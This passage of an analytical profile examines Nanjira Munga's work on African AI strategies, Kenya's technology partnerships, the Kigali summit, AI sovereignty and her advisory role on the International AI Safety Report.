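Munga and Sharma accepted that "some dependencies are inevitable" and that cooperation among developing countries would not solve every problem. Brazil's national supercomputer, one of their examples of public ownership, uses Nvidia's technology. In June, Munga wrote that partnerships must build local skills without "new dependencies or technology lock-in", and that the deal would diversify Kenya's partners. A country can buy American chips and also learn from India, and most governments would want to do both.

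This works as a principle, but the draft deal does little to put it into practice. Its training, joint research and local language models would help Kenya build things itself. But none of its seven parts would make it easier for Kenya to leave an American supplier, for instance by requiring that ministries be able to move their data and software to another cloud. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the Trump administration's offer of "sovereign AI". Partner countries decide how to configure and govern their systems, but the US still controls or supplies the chips, leading models and cloud services those systems use.

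African governments' bargaining power matters because an American company has little reason to offer an easy exit unless someone insists. Folashadé Soulé's report on how such bargaining works, *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition*, includes Munga alongside Eliud Owalo, Kenya's former ICT minister.

Kenya could insist on an arrangement modelled on the IndiaAI Mission. American companies would own and run the machines, while the Kenyan government would pay for part of the capacity and decide who could use it and at what price. Kenya would still depend on American chips, but its startups and universities would not have to accept whatever terms a foreign cloud company offered. Munga had described this arrangement four months before she published the draft deal, and it would fit under the deal's infrastructure heading.

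## AI governance in Africa and the International AI Safety Report

Munga's case for a US–Kenya technology deal relied partly on Kenya's AI strategy, in which the government asks for foreign partners. Many other African governments have written similar documents. In September 2025, Munga and Sylvester Quansah, a research analyst in Carnegie's Africa Program, examined these documents in *Understanding Africa’s AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah 2025). The paper also reports what officials said about AI at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda.

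### What governments have written

Munga and Quansah used AfTech to count twelve national AI strategies and three national AI policies. A strategy usually sets a direction and a road map, while a policy usually sets more specific guidelines and principles. But the two overlap so much in practice that the distinction matters little.

All of these documents are "soft law", which guides conduct but cannot be enforced in court like a statute. The other approaches in the study are self-governance by industry, hard law such as the European Union's AI Act, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. African countries also have data protection and cybersecurity laws that apply to AI. Munga and Quansah wrote that AI-specific documents are "generally considered the most effective" for coordinating AI, but they did not test this. A data protection authority that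 can fine companies may well matter more than an AI strategy.

Eight of the fifteen documents appeared within fifteen months. Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia published theirs in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia followed in the first quarter of 2025.

The study also counted two continental frameworks. One is a blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. The other is the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which Munga and Quansah treat as the "anchor" for the Union's 55 members. One of its fifteen recommendations is that each country write its own AI strategy or policy. The strategy ties AI to Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and emphasises health, education and agriculture. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge, the Union's tone has sobered since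 2017, moving from early "grand proclamations" to more precise directives in 2024.

National governments have similar priorities. Agriculture, government services and health are the most common sectors in their documents, though each country has its own list. Egypt chose its uses of AI by asking whether the technology was mature enough, whether society would benefit and whether the investment would pay off. Kenya matched its choices to the government's existing economic programme.

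The documents also list "enablers", which a country needs before it can develop AI of its own. Governance and talent appear in every country's plans, followed by data, research and innovation, and digital infrastructure. This order reflects how often governments name each enabler, which may differ from how much they need it.

There does not seem to be a newer AfTech count of AI documents. In April 2026, Munga referred to "steady growth" without giving a total. Ghana's cabinet approved a strategy in February 2026, and Zimbabwe launched one in March. These would bring the national total to at least seventeen if the 2025 count included no earlier version of either. South Africa published a draft and then withdrew it in April because it contained fictitious citations generated by the AI tools used to help write it, iAfrica reported.

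### The economic estimate

Munga and Quansah's study opens with an estimate that AI could add $2.9 billion to $4.8 billion to Africa's economy by 2030, which African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) repeated. The lower figure is almost certainly a thousand times too small. It probably comes from AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), which puts the gain at $2.9 trillion. Munga and Quansah also describe a planned $60 billion AI fund for the continent, which would make little sense if the whole benefit were under $5 billion. The source of the upper figure is unclear.

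The corrected number is not very reliable either. AI4D multiplied a global value for AI of $16.5 trillion a year by 2.5%, Africa's share of the world economy, to get about $0.4 trillion a year, or $2.9 trillion over the seven years from 2024 to 2030. This assumes that Africa benefits from AI in proportion to the size of its economy, which is probably optimistic because AI4D itself found large gaps in the continent's data, skills and computing power.

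### The Kigali summit

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa on 3–4 April 2025. Forty-nine African countries, the African Union and Smart Africa endorsed the resulting Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. They committed to developing talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and cooperation between institutions. The declaration also announced the $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council to promote AI projects and governance across the continent. Five months later, Munga and Quansah noted that details of the fund had yet to emerge.

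Carnegie and Smart Africa held a ministerial dialogue alongside the summit. The study quotes participants without naming them. They complained mainly that Africa imports most of its AI from developers who design it without African needs in mind. One speaker wanted AI built "with Africa, by Africa, and for Africa". Another rejected the idea of a race in which Africans have to catch up, and suggested other goals, such as models that work better in African languages or need less energy and computing power.

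Participants said only 3% of the world's AI specialists live in Africa, and that training more would lead to emigration unless local employers wanted their skills. Togo's government planned to train 50,000 people in AI skills by 2025 and another 50,000 each year after that. Nigeria's government was working with universities and companies on a language model in five local languages. Participants wanted national policies to fit the Continental AI Strategy, but warned governments against "copy-pasting". They also wanted rules for moving data between countries.

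Munga and Quansah's own conclusions are more general. They called African AI governance "bold and purpose driven" and said the dialogue supported what they had found in the documents. This is weak support because the participants were likely to agree. They included officials of the governments that write such documents, and Smart Africa, the co-host, had written one of the two continental frameworks.

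The study's other conclusion, that governments now need to move "from strategy to implementation", is much better supported. Africa had less than 1% of the world's data centres in 2024, and the study cites estimates that closing the continent's gaps in data, computing and skills would cost more than $7 billion.

### AI sovereignty

The study describes sovereign AI as developing local models together with the computing power and data they need. One participant thought governments should treat creating and governing AI as "a matter of sovereignty" because the technology influences how people live and think.

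African countries fall far short of this standard. Morocco and South Africa have the continent's most advanced supercomputers, but a shortage of GPUs limits the ability to train large models across Africa. The study's main example of new investment is a plan by Cassava Technologies, an African company, to spend up to $720 million on an "AI factory" with Nvidia. The project would serve Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. Its machines would be in Africa, but it would depend on an American partner.

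Zawya's *Why no African country will be self sufficient in AI* gives a definition of sovereignty that is easier to meet, under which a sovereign country chooses what it depends on, can inspect and modify the systems its government uses, and can switch providers. This seems more useful for a country that will never make its own chips. The participants in Kigali partly took this view when they advised governments to keep their freedom of action in foreign partnerships.

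Munga's University of Oxford profile quotes her as saying that a "vibrant tech ecosystem" would put Africa "on the path to digital sovereignty". But a country with hundreds of startups may still lack control over its technology if they all rent computing power from the same foreign company. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jani (2026) drew on research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes increase dependence.

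### Foreign companies and missing budgets

In their draft policies, Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa all identified reliance on American technology companies as a problem, according to iAfrica. Critics doubt these policies will change much.

Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* attributes the problem in its title to the idea of "development", around which governments organise their plans. The African Union asks foreign partners to help speed up the use of AI and also warns that foreign AI may undermine sovereignty. Both positions count as "development", so the idea gives officials no way to choose between them. It also lets companies that governments should regulate appear as partners.

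Nigeria is the main example. Its government described its AI strategy as "guided" by a Google report that recommends cloud-first policies, which would help Google sell cloud services. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the strategy workshop, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund for carrying out the strategy. Munga and Quansah report that Nigeria credited its diaspora with helping to shape the strategy, but they do not mention Google's part.

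Funding is the other weakness. Zimbabwe's government promises "computational sovereignty" in a country where 60% of people are offline, but its strategy has no detailed budget. In *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, the Global Center on AI Governance asks whether such plans address shortages of skills, infrastructure and finance at all. In the academic article *Strategy as governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2026) found that recent African AI policies put considerable emphasis on the technology's opportunities.

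Just Security recommends specific duties in place of general goals:

- the same minimum wage for outsourced AI workers as for people in equivalent domestic jobs
- rules on where companies store and process African training data
- compulsory mental health care for people who moderate or label content

The labour proposals address an omission in the Continental AI Strategy, which does not cover the working conditions of data labellers, who have earned as little as $1.32 an hour in Kenya. The data proposal is harder to defend, because strict storage rules could obstruct the single digital market that many African governments want.

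Stricter laws would not remove the imbalance of power either. When South Africa tried to reform its copyright law, a process under way since 2015, the US threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade benefits. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, calls the general danger "governance without power".

Munga does not appear to have answered these critics directly, and the study came out before most of their articles. It addresses funding more fully than corporate power. It treats finance as an enabler, notes that the Africa AI Fund lacks details, and calls for action instead of more declarations. The study discusses foreign companies' ownership of African data but otherwise treats companies mainly as investors and partners. Munga went further in her 2026 proposals, looking with Sharma for ways to give poorer countries more bargaining power over computing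 and including labour standards for data labelling in her draft US–Kenya deal.

### The International AI Safety Report

Munga has also advised on the International AI Safety Report, which deals mostly with the risks of the most advanced AI systems. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of these systems. The UK, as host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce it and supplied a secretariat, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

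The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It reviews research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition sorts the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons
- malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of human control
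- systemic risks to jobs and human autonomy

A recurring theme is the "evidence dilemma" that governments face because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people unprotected.

The 2026 edition went through several stages:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
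2. Three groups reviewed a combined draft: a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society.
3. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

The senior advisers are therefore reviewers. They can criticise the draft, but the writing team has full discretion over the content.

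Munga advised on both full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to her Just Security profile and the contributor lists. She is one of the senior advisers listed in the January 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) and one of 24 in the 2026 edition. She is also listed in the two shorter updates of October and November 2025. The author list of the interim version (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) does not include her, so she probably joined between May 2024 and January 2025.

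It is unclear what she contributed. Carnegie describes her as "foregrounding African priorities", and someone clearly needs to. None of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 is listed with an African institution, and Munga appears to be the only one whose research is mainly about Africa. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had government nominees on the separate expert panel. Kenya's representative in 2025 came from the ICT ministry, where Munga used to work.

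The 2025 edition had a section on the subject closest to Munga's research, the "global AI R&D divide", which is the gap between countries in AI research and development. The 2026 edition has none, because Bengio narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating a United Nations panel. It does mention that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. There is no public record of whether Munga supported the narrower scope.

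Her role as an adviser does not show that she agrees with the findings. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser, and the 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions". The advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually.

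### Munga's statements on AI risk

Munga's writing on the dangers of AI mostly concerns dependence and exclusion. In the 2025 study, she and Quansah discuss foreign control of data, models that reflect too little African data, and the concentration of computing power in the US and China. They give much less space to safety. They report that participants in Kigali wanted "safe, inclusive, and responsible" AI, with detailed national rules and common African Union standards. They mention the International AI Safety Report as an example of international cooperation but do not discuss its findings.

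Munga's contributor profiles at Just Security and Tech Policy Press list AI governance among her subjects. Her World Politics Review profile describes her research as covering the digital economy, inclusion and partnerships, and does not mention AI. It is unclear how much of her writing for these outlets and Lawfare is about AI.

Her most direct statement about frontier risks, in her April 2026 infrastructure brief, is that connectivity "must not be deprioritized" as international discussions turn to such risks. She did not say that frontier risks are exaggerated or that governments should spend less on them.

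Her concern is reasonable, because ministers and small delegations have limited time, and African governments can do far more about their own networks than about how American and Chinese companies train their models. But people without internet access still face some frontier risks, such as a pandemic caused by an AI-assisted biological weapon.

Munga does not appear to have said publicly how likely she thinks such a catastrophe is, or whether AI could escape human control. Her argument for connectivity doesn't depend on either answer, since a government can fund rural networks and also send an expert to review the next safety report.
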